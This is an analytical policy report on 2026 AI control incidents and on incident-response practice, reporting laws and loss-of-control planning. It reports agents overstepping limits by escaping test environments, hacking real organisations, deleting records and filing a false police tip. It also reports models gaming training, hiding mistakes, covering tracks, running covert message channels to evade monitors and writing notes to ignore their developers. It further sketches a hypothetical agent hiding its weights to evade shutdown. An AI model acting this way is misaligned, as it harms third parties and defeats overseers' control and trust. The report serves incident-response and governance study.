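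The other case that drew attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. An operator can hardly list every unwelcome thing an agent might do on a random web page, and the US agencies' definition of a control incident allows for unstated limits. It is less clear that a single tip, which ended up in a spam folder, is "significant" enough to qualify.

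The dates of the best-documented cases follow the same pattern.

| Incident | First harmful act | Company found it | Victim told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Three break-ins (Anthropic) | April, for the earliest | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
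| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |

In every row, finding the incident took far longer than telling the victim about it. The Philadelphia police waited 81 days to be told, and for the first nine or ten weeks nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to report. Hoefer draws attention to the difference between these two delays. A notification deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have done little to shorten the longest delays.

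Outsiders sometimes noticed incidents first. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents took over a little-known German wiki to exchange messages, and that OpenAI confirmed this in September, after others had published a report on it. Parekh describes another outside report, based on data from the research firm Transluce, that found OpenAI's agents had hit a United Nations data site more than 16,000 times between April and June and bypassed a filter meant to stop them.

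### Telling the people affected

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip a week or two after finding it. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. An ordinary spam filter had prevented the harm weeks before Anthropic knew about the tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it.

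Anthropic also notified each government agency involved in the October cases and briefed the White House. Bot Mutiny reports that the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This form of containment is broad, simple and practical for tests, but it would be much harder for a company whose customers rely on agents that browse the web.

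Sometimes a company can't notify the people affected by an incident. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed dozens of incidents in which agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The data included 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. According to Parekh, OpenAI worked to remove most of the images but said that it could not notify the people who had supplied them. In an ordinary bank theft, the bank can at least notify the victims because it knows who owns each account.

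Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents, the oldest from October 2025, and announced a new procedure for publishing such cases. Fried and Sabin describe models that hid mistakes, searched for leaked access keys and put data on public file-hosting sites without asking the user. One unreleased model kept summaries to track long tasks and wrote instructions to itself in them, including directions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 summaries containing such instructions.

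Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident and appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complicated cases, generally those involving other companies, take longer, and the Hugging Face case would have been one of them. The right to appeal may matter more than the deadlines, since in May and June people at OpenAI had seen the problem but the organisation had not acted on it.

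### Tens of thousands of episodes

On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved unexpectedly. According to Parekh's account of the report, models had got around restrictions, escaped test environments and tried to evade monitors. Many of the episodes were not yet public, and Axios's sources expected the total to grow.

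The number is alarming but hard to interpret. Some episodes came from red-teaming and may mean only that the testers did their job, while others happened in the real world. Without a breakdown by type and severity, nobody can turn the total into a rate of control incidents or say whether models are getting worse. The total does show that sorting the reports has become a large job. A procedure built around one commander and one incident at a time would struggle with thousands of possible incidents, a few of which might be as serious as the Hugging Face incident.

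Incidents have also happened outside OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta has said that one of its models broke into a real system during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests.

None of these incidents was catastrophic. Staff could cancel stolen credentials, rebuild servers and withdraw visa applications, and the agents did not resist being shut down. OpenAI could shut down its research model without cutting off any customers. Nobody has yet had to contain a model while hospitals or power companies depended on it, so the five and a half hours that OpenAI took on 19 July are a poor guide to how long a response would take in that situation. The delay might be shorter if the danger were obvious,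 or longer if stopping the model were dangerous.

Most of the evidence also comes from the companies whose models caused the incidents, and their accounts have changed. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. It regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It also reported that one model had deleted records at a victim company, which the July post had not mentioned. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the corrections, but anyone who relied on its first account would have partly misjudged the incidents.

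Outside checks have been limited. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its agents' behaviour only from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June decision to let the evaluation run. In Congress, Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that its answers to an earlier letter were insufficient. The company had not released the logs he asked for or told him how many times in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised container.

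## Where do ordinary practices fall short in a severe frontier failure?

The phases of the incident response lifecycle hold up fairly well in a severe frontier failure, since people still have to notice the failure, stop it and repair the damage. The weak points are the five unstated assumptions behind the procedures, and a sixth, that people have time to think before they act. A severe failure may break one of these assumptions and leave the rest intact. Robert Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps cloud customers during incidents, however, wrote in an abstract for NIST's May workshop (NIST, 2026) that every phase needs rethinking when a model or an agent is under attack.

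### Control of the system

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers has the control that the guides assume, even during serious misuse. If a criminal asks a hosted chatbot for help with a biological weapon, the developer can close the account, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. OpenAI also narrowly kept control of its research model in July, because staff could shut down each copy once they found it.

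Deployers have less control than developers. A hospital that uses another company's model can disconnect it but can't examine or repair it. In critical services, disconnecting a model may also be unsafe. Grid operators, for example, might be able to switch off a faulty forecasting model in seconds but have no safe way to run the grid without it. If a model's weights get out, even the developer has no control over the copies.

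### A sound earlier version

Rollback works when a fault entered the system at a known moment, as with a faulty update. Poisoned data can also be traced to a known moment if the organisation kept good provenance records, as the bank in the earlier example did. Rollback can also work against misuse, because an older model may be too weak to help someone make a weapon, but honest users lose the newer abilities too.

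Rolling back is much less dependable when ordinary training produced the fault. The bank could look for the date of the first bad record, but unauthorised communication between OpenAI's agents gradually became more common during training, so there is no obvious point to return to.

The computers around a model may also remain insecure after a repair. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that OpenAI's clean-up in early July left behind a signing key and some code for forging login tokens, where anyone in the test environment could read them. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found them, made itself an administrator and reached the company's store of secrets. This was an ordinary failure of eradication, for which the standard remedy is to replace every key that an intruder may have touched.

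### An outside opponent

In NIST's working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, the AI system is the "victim or target", according to the slides for *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). This definition fits stolen weights, poisoned data and prompt injection, where responders can look for an adversary and shut them out, but it doesn't fit an accident, which has no adversary, or an agent that goes beyond its task.

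In August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent it was testing had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes how the agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer faced an ordinary attack, and the usual defences (rejecting the code, blocking the accounts) were the right ones. But the institute had no intruder to expel, because the attack came from its own test.

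The assumption would fail more seriously if a model worked against the people handling the incident. Companies now use models to sort alerts and search old transcripts, so a response team could be relying on the model it is investigating, or on a closely related one. None of the incidents disclosed in 2026 involved a model sabotaging a response in this way.

### Trustworthy logs

Logs are fairly reliable in an outage, and in most misuse of a hosted model, because the user's requests pass through servers that the user can't alter. But if a thief runs stolen weights, the developer has no logs of what the copy does, and an agent with administrator access may be able to change the records. One of Anthropic's models deleted records at a victim company, although there is no sign that it was trying to hide.

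SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, based a readiness checklist on the July break-in. One good test in it is whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, rather than only report that it found no evidence of tampering. A checksum stored beforehand, out of the intruder's reach, can show that a model file is unchanged, while a clean log from a server the intruder controlled is much weaker evidence.

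### Reversible harm

Ordinary guides measure recovery by when the service returns. That makes sense for an outage or a run of fraudulent payments, but it means little if a model has helped someone release a pathogen, or if a blackout has killed patients who depended on ventilators. The company may also be running normally the same day private data leaks, but the data cannot be recovered once others have copied it.

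When harm could be irreversible, responders should also consider what could happen next when they score severity. OWASP's scale depends largely on the effects of an incident, so an agent that has obtained a powerful password but not yet used it may get a low score. If using the password could cause irreversible harm, responders have to stop the agent before it does so.

### Time to deliberate

Containment will start late if it has to wait for a person to wake up, read the alert and find a manager. The agents inside Hugging Face took nearly three actions a minute, which amounts to about 40 actions in the 15 minutes that OWASP allows for starting containment, and about 900 in the five and a half hours that OpenAI needed on 19 July.

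On 3 December, Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA had reached the same conclusion about intrusions that use AI agents. The agency described such intrusions across government and critical infrastructure and urged organisations to authorise containment in advance. Saul (2026) suggested that workshop participants start by drawing up one decision tree showing what staff can isolate without breaking the live service and what they would lose by doing nothing. In Saul's view, teams that respond well do so because they have settled these questions beforehand, not because they are faster than others.

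Some severe failures leave time to respond, but the difficulty is getting anyone to declare an incident. The invented bank's data went bad over two months, and a society that slowly becomes unable to run its infrastructure without AI might have years.

### When control is very costly or impossible to regain

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher (2026) of Wichita State University tries to plan for failures that could break all of these assumptions at once. The paper takes its definition of loss of control (LOC) from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The definition covers only cases in which nobody controls an AI system any more and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This is far narrower than the US agencies' "control incident". The July break-in is closest to what Gruetzemacher calls "sub-LOC", in which oversight has weakened but there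 is still a straightforward way to restore it.

Society needs a plan for responding and recovering when regaining control is extremely costly, but such a plan is useless when regaining control is impossible. In that case, only work done beforehand is worthwhile. Gruetzemacher calls this work resilience. It aims to turn impossible cases into extremely costly ones by relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a far more intelligent system couldn't get around. For example, engineers could build autonomous machines whose hardware accepts only cryptographically authorised commands, or give power stations a rapid physical shutdown that only people can operate.

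Resilience also means ensuring that people can survive drastic containment measures. Officials will hesitate to cut off networks or power if people would starve as a result, so stockpiling food, medicine and spare power equipment makes them more likely to act in time.

Gruetzemacher then separates accidental loss of control from the adversarial kind, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. An accident might involve many agents reacting to one another faster than anyone can follow, as in a stock market flash crash. The remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off that is easy to reset, like the rule that halts US share trading when prices plunge. Against an adversarial system, the authorities would take increasingly severe measures, each approved at a higher level, and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

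| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, controls on computing power | Cutting networks, denying the system computing power |
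| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting off power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

The largest departure from ordinary practice comes after containment. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that has hidden pieces of its weights on thousands of home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the authorities are reported to be relaxing their restrictions, the program reassembles the model and restarts it. Lifting containment before finding the pieces would therefore let the agent return. If nobody could find them, the surest remedies would be to keep the networks off indefinitely or to replace the hardware.

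All of this is a thought experiment, and it is weakest on the first hour. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out detection and verification, but the choice between the two kinds of response depends on them. A breaker that resets quickly is the wrong choice if an adversary is waiting for the reset. The harshest measures require very high confidence, which Gruetzemacher concedes may not come quickly. The argument that resilience is politically easy is also more convincing for circuit breakers than for spare power equipment, which someone would have to fund.

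### Released and stolen weights

Withdrawing a model is the strongest deployment correction a developer has, but it can't work on weights that other people already hold. If the developer deletes the download page for an openly released model, saved copies remain, and the developer can't force an update on them.

Theft and open release differ mainly in the number of copies. Just after a theft, there may be only one stolen copy, so police or a compute provider might still find it and switch it off. After an open release, anyone may have a copy, and nobody knows everyone who does. In both cases, most of the response falls to organisations that never owned the model. Compute providers can refuse to run it, software makers can fix the weaknesses it is good at finding, and laboratories that sell DNA can check orders more carefully.

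The two new definitions don't help much when a model is stolen. A thief who directs the model has control of it, so the situation isn't loss of control in Gruetzemacher's sense. If the model does as the thief instructs, it isn't a control incident either. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. That emphasis is right, because prevention can achieve far more than any response after the weights have been copied.

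### The case that July was an ordinary failure

Horatau, a security engineer, thinks little about the July break-in was specific to AI. OpenAI had trained a model to find weaknesses and be persistent, then ran it in an environment not built to hold hostile code. The agents could leave one another messages in their shared software store without breaking into anything. Makers of web browsers have long assumed that their own isolation will eventually fail, so they add further barriers and monitoring. On this view, OpenAI did not apply a lesson its industry had learned over 30 years, and the environment partly explains much of what its report presents as the model's ability.

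Mario Vuksan writes in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) that nearly all of the year's agent incidents came through the software supply chain, the outside code that programs download and depend on, and had little to do with how capable the models were. Vuksan co-founded ReversingLabs, which sells protection against supply chain problems.

Their account explains how the agents got out, why the clean-up failed and why OpenAI's staff had usable warnings weeks in advance. It also fits the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which began with an internet connection that somebody had left open by mistake. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped tests and hacked real organisations. It also reports experts' view that the test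 environments lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring. If four well-funded companies made such mistakes within months, neglect of the basics is a likely cause.

Even responders following established practice would have had trouble with the alert of 27 June, because probing for weaknesses was also part of the test. Better isolation would have reduced the harm from letting the run continue, but it would not have helped them decide what counts as suspicious behaviour in a hacking test.

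The account also leaves out what happens to the intruder afterwards. A company that expels a human attacker no longer has to deal with that person, but a developer may still be training the model that broke in, and may plan to sell it. The agents also adapted after OpenAI blocked the original message board, making a new one and encoding their messages in folder names, although Horatau could fairly reply that a persistent human attacker would have adapted too. Some of the year's other incidents involved no break-in. Submitting a false tip to the Philadelphia police required only a public web form and permission to browse. Good isolation in a laboratory also does little about a criminal who misuses a model that is already on sale.

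### The ten practices of October 2026

The US agencies' voluntary practices are the first official extension of incident response to failures of this kind, and they fall between the two views. They build on established cybersecurity guidance, and one of them advises developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, which is almost exactly Horatau's lesson. But the agencies also hold that agents raise new problems because they act autonomously and can behave differently each time.

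| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

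The new concern in detection is that the monitor itself may not be trustworthy. Johnson reports that the agencies warn against relying solely on AI systems to watch and restrain the models under test. They also want testers to search their own systems for places where agents could leave notes for one another. Chris Painter, the president of METR, had told Congress earlier in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts suggest that Painter is right about the volume. In practice, companies can therefore follow the warning only by having people check samples and the most serious alerts, and by adding ordinary technical barriers that don't depend on any model's judgement.

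The response stage begins earlier than in the older AI guides. The agencies ask companies to build ways to quickly block or terminate an agent's activity after a near miss as well as after an incident. They also want a written policy that matches defined scenarios to responses, with software that enforces it automatically. Under such a policy, the unapproved message board could have been enough to stop the evaluation in late May, before anyone had found a break-in. The drawback is more false alarms, and a company whose agents often come across forgotten passwords would have to stop them often.

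In SP 800-61, the test for recovery is whether an organisation has restored what the incident damaged. OpenAI could have met that test on 7 July, when the rebuilt server was working, but agents were getting out again the next day. Practice 7 sets a more useful condition by requiring staff to verify and strengthen the containment before any agent resumes. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being briefed on the risks. Judging whether the model itself is fit to return is harder than checking its containment.

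Reporting is a separate stage, whereas the older guide treats it as part of the response. Companies should also create channels for incoming reports, so that an outsider under attack from an AI agent can reach the people responsible for it. Such channels would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence for days before they compared it.

The practices deal best with an opponent inside the company, untrustworthy monitoring and lack of time. They are intended for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the agencies add that deployers may find them useful. They therefore suit a failure inside a laboratory better than the failure of a model that hospitals already depend on. When the NSA announced them, it gave three examples of harm: unauthorised network activity, unauthorised removal of data,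 and break-ins. All three are computer-security problems, although the agencies' definition also covers machinery and payments.

### What remains missing

On 2 November, NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop attended by more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. The workshop followed from the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025. Raunak and Cihon told participants that the plan calls for preparations to limit the effects on critical services if AI systems fail.

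Besides an update of SP 800-61, NIST names several areas for future work: new resources to help model developers prepare, better ways to monitor systems, collect evidence and share information about incidents, and a clearer division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users. The participants identified monitoring and coordination as weak two months before both failed publicly in the Hugging Face break-in. None of the areas listed in NIST's announcement deals specifically with a model that its developer can no longer withdraw.

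Another complaint, from Parnes (2026) in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, is that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident-response tools for cloud systems, and would benefit if more companies prepared for attacks by other people's agents. The criticism still has some merit, because although the practices ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, they offer little help in the first hours to a victim that has never heard of the developer.

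SANS's checklist is more useful to a company in that position. With it, the company can check whether its plan covers a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what it owes its own customers. The company can also check whether it could switch to a model under its own control if its usual provider's model refused to analyse the evidence. Hugging Face's staff ran into such a refusal in July.

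## Which failures must be reported, to whom and how fast?

NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to notify the government of a control incident, but their ten practices are voluntary. Binding duties to report AI failures exist in California and the European Union, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. The public has learned very little about the 2026 incidents through these laws. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance think tank, notes that news of them came from independent researchers, hacked companies, government testers and the developers themselves. According to the brief, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

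### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The full text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

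- Somebody accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour don't count.

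A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

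New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, differs from SB 53 mainly in its deadline. California gives developers 15 days from discovering the incident, according to the codified version in the legal database Counsel Stack. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe that one has.

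When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a monitor flags a reportable incident on a Monday, and engineers are fairly sure by that evening what happened but take another week to confirm it. In New York, the report is due on Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the engineers confirmed it, and the report might arrive 22 days after the alert.

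If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require developers to disclose it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. For ordinary reports, the states' forms have to cover only the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers may file an amended report when they learn more.

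Both states also require large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Officials may therefore learn about a danger inside a company before any incident occurs, but only if the company has assessed it.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs to this class.

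A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no minimum number of victims or amount of financial loss.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets exact deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of weights, or a model copying its own weights out), ten days for a death and 15 days for the remaining harms. The count starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The deadline may be shorter for a breach than for a death because a breach can still be going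 on when the report arrives. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined. A company that hasn't signed still has to report under the Act, but it can argue about what "undue delay" means.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
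|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, with the same definition | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code |
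| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
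| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be €600 million, while California's would be less than an hour's turnover. In both American states the fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under these laws for failing to.

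New York opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). DIGIT, the office that runs the portal, will also oversee incident reports, and a week after the portal opened the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes both). Illinois will be the third state with reporting requirements when its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect in 2027. The governor signed the act on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

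None of the reporting duties in the table requires a developer to tell the victim. Other laws might, for example when personal data leaks, but a company in Hugging Face's position can't count on being notified under SB 53 or RAISE.

### The Hugging Face incident under each law

In July, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. SB 53 lists both as dangerous conduct, but the law doesn't cover the incident because the result didn't meet its requirements.

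| Kind of critical safety incident | What happened in July | Words that exclude it, or may do so |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with weights | Agents stole passwords and private code, with no known theft of weights | "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack by unsupervised agents, with limited damage | "more than 50 people"; "more than one billion dollars" |
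| Loss of control | Agents got out of a test and into another company's servers | "causing death or bodily injury" |
| Deception of the developer | Agents replaced a blocked message board with encoded folder names | "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Deception is the hardest of the four to rule out, because it's the only one that doesn't require anyone to suffer harm. The exclusion for tests probably wouldn't apply, since OpenAI designed the benchmark to measure hacking, not deceit towards OpenAI. It's less clear that the agents used "deceptive techniques". Encoding messages in folder names looks like hiding, but the agents may have been using whatever storage still worked. Even deception would be reportable only if it demonstrated a materially greater risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Officials can reasonably disagree about whether it did, and a company deciding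 whether to report itself has an incentive to conclude that it didn't.

One of the cases that OpenAI disclosed in September fits the deception clause better. Fried and Sabin describe models that left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating. The models were deceiving their developer, and they did so during training rather than in a test for deception. The phrase about catastrophic risk could still exclude this case.

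New York's law uses the same words, so an identical break-in in January 2027 still wouldn't require a report. The act also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The main model in July was an unreleased research model, so the act would cover it only if OpenAI had developed or run it partly in New York.

New York's shorter deadline would have made little difference in July even if the incident had qualified. OpenAI recognised its role on 19–20 July and announced it on 21 July, well within both states' limits. A lower reporting threshold could have mattered much more. If the suspicious activity of 27 June had been reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began, and California's 15-day deadline on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

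In the EU, OpenAI did notify the authorities, according to GovAI. The European wording is much easier to satisfy because "serious harm to property" has no minimum sum and the harm can be indirect. An attack that gave agents full control of a live server, along with passwords and private code, plausibly meets it. The attack also looks like a "serious cybersecurity breach", which the code gives companies five days to report, so the report would have been due around 25 July.

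Even so, the notification doesn't prove that OpenAI had a duty to make it. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. The main model involved in July had not gone on sale, although others involved may have. A cautious company would notify even without a duty to. The risk of a fine can't have been the reason, because the Commission's power to fine these providers began only on 2 August.

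Lawmakers in both states had considered a broader trigger. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, both set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents that included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The incident had to increase the risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. With that trigger, officials would have had a much stronger basis for demanding a report in July.

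Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, considers the narrower law a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the vetoed bill (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, LAist, 2026).

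### The federal government

In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications on a real government website, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately report any incident with their models and promptly repair the harm. Hoefer recounts that the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later. It assigned Emil Michael, Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices the next day.

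The task force is interested in any incident involving an advanced model, including jailbreaks and break-ins by outsiders. The agencies' practices cover only control incidents and near misses, and they provide channels for sharing information about both with the three agencies.

The practices don't bind anyone, and the demand for immediate disclosure probably doesn't either. Hoefer's account of the demand mentions no statute, deadline in hours or fine to back up the word "must". Companies may comply anyway, because they want federal contracts and good relations with the White House. This pressure works best on companies that already talk to the government. Until Michael's process produces a definition, each company also has to decide for itself what counts as an incident.

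A voluntary federal document could become binding through state law. Both California and New York let the responsible office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead of the state one, but if it does, failing to meet the federal standard violates state law. The October practices may not qualify because they define an incident differently, but whatever Michael designs might qualify.

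Congress could also replace the state duties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would create federal requirements for incident reporting and independent audits, create an emergency authority, and override state law on three specific functions. SB 53 expressly states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Whether a federal law would improve reporting depends on which events trigger the duty to report. A law that combined California's definition with a 24-hour deadline would still not have required a report of what happened in July.

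### Voluntary disclosure by companies

OpenAI's September procedure covers far more than any of the three laws. It has no injury threshold, and OpenAI says it favours transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain. The procedure also calls for a public account, whereas reports to California or New York are confidential. The targets for publishing simpler cases are six and 12 business days, or at least eight and 16 calendar days.

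The exceptions weaken OpenAI's targets. Complex cases involving other companies have no fixed deadline, and those are the cases in which outsiders may be in danger. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before finishing an investigation, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Kai Chen of OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. Because the targets are voluntary, OpenAI could also drop them if they became inconvenient.

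SB 53 could make such promises harder to drop. Every large developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. If OpenAI put its six- and 12-day promises in its framework, the state could fine it up to $1 million for breaking them. The risk of a fine would also give OpenAI a reason to promise less, and a company can amend its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

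Developers also exchange information privately. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats from people trying to attack or steal models, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes.

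The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) insists that information sharing be kept separate from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and depends on trust, whereas reporting follows a defined event, is mostly compulsory and usually goes one way, from a company to an authority. Companies will tell competitors about fewer weaknesses if doing so means they must also report them to a regulator. The forum therefore wants mandatory reporting limited to clearly defined, serious events, with voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings.

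The distinction is sensible, but events after the forum published its brief in May showed a problem with the part about near misses. Even OpenAI's own incident leaders didn't hear about the unapproved message board there, and Anthropic looked for break-ins by its models only after OpenAI's announcement in July. Companies can't voluntarily report what they haven't recognised or looked for. A duty to report would at least give somebody inside the company the job of looking.

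### Near misses and failures inside the laboratory

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The case for including near misses is that they are more common than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses. Hoefer says they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, not just what failed in one accident. GovAI also calls for independent investigations and rules on what data developers must keep.

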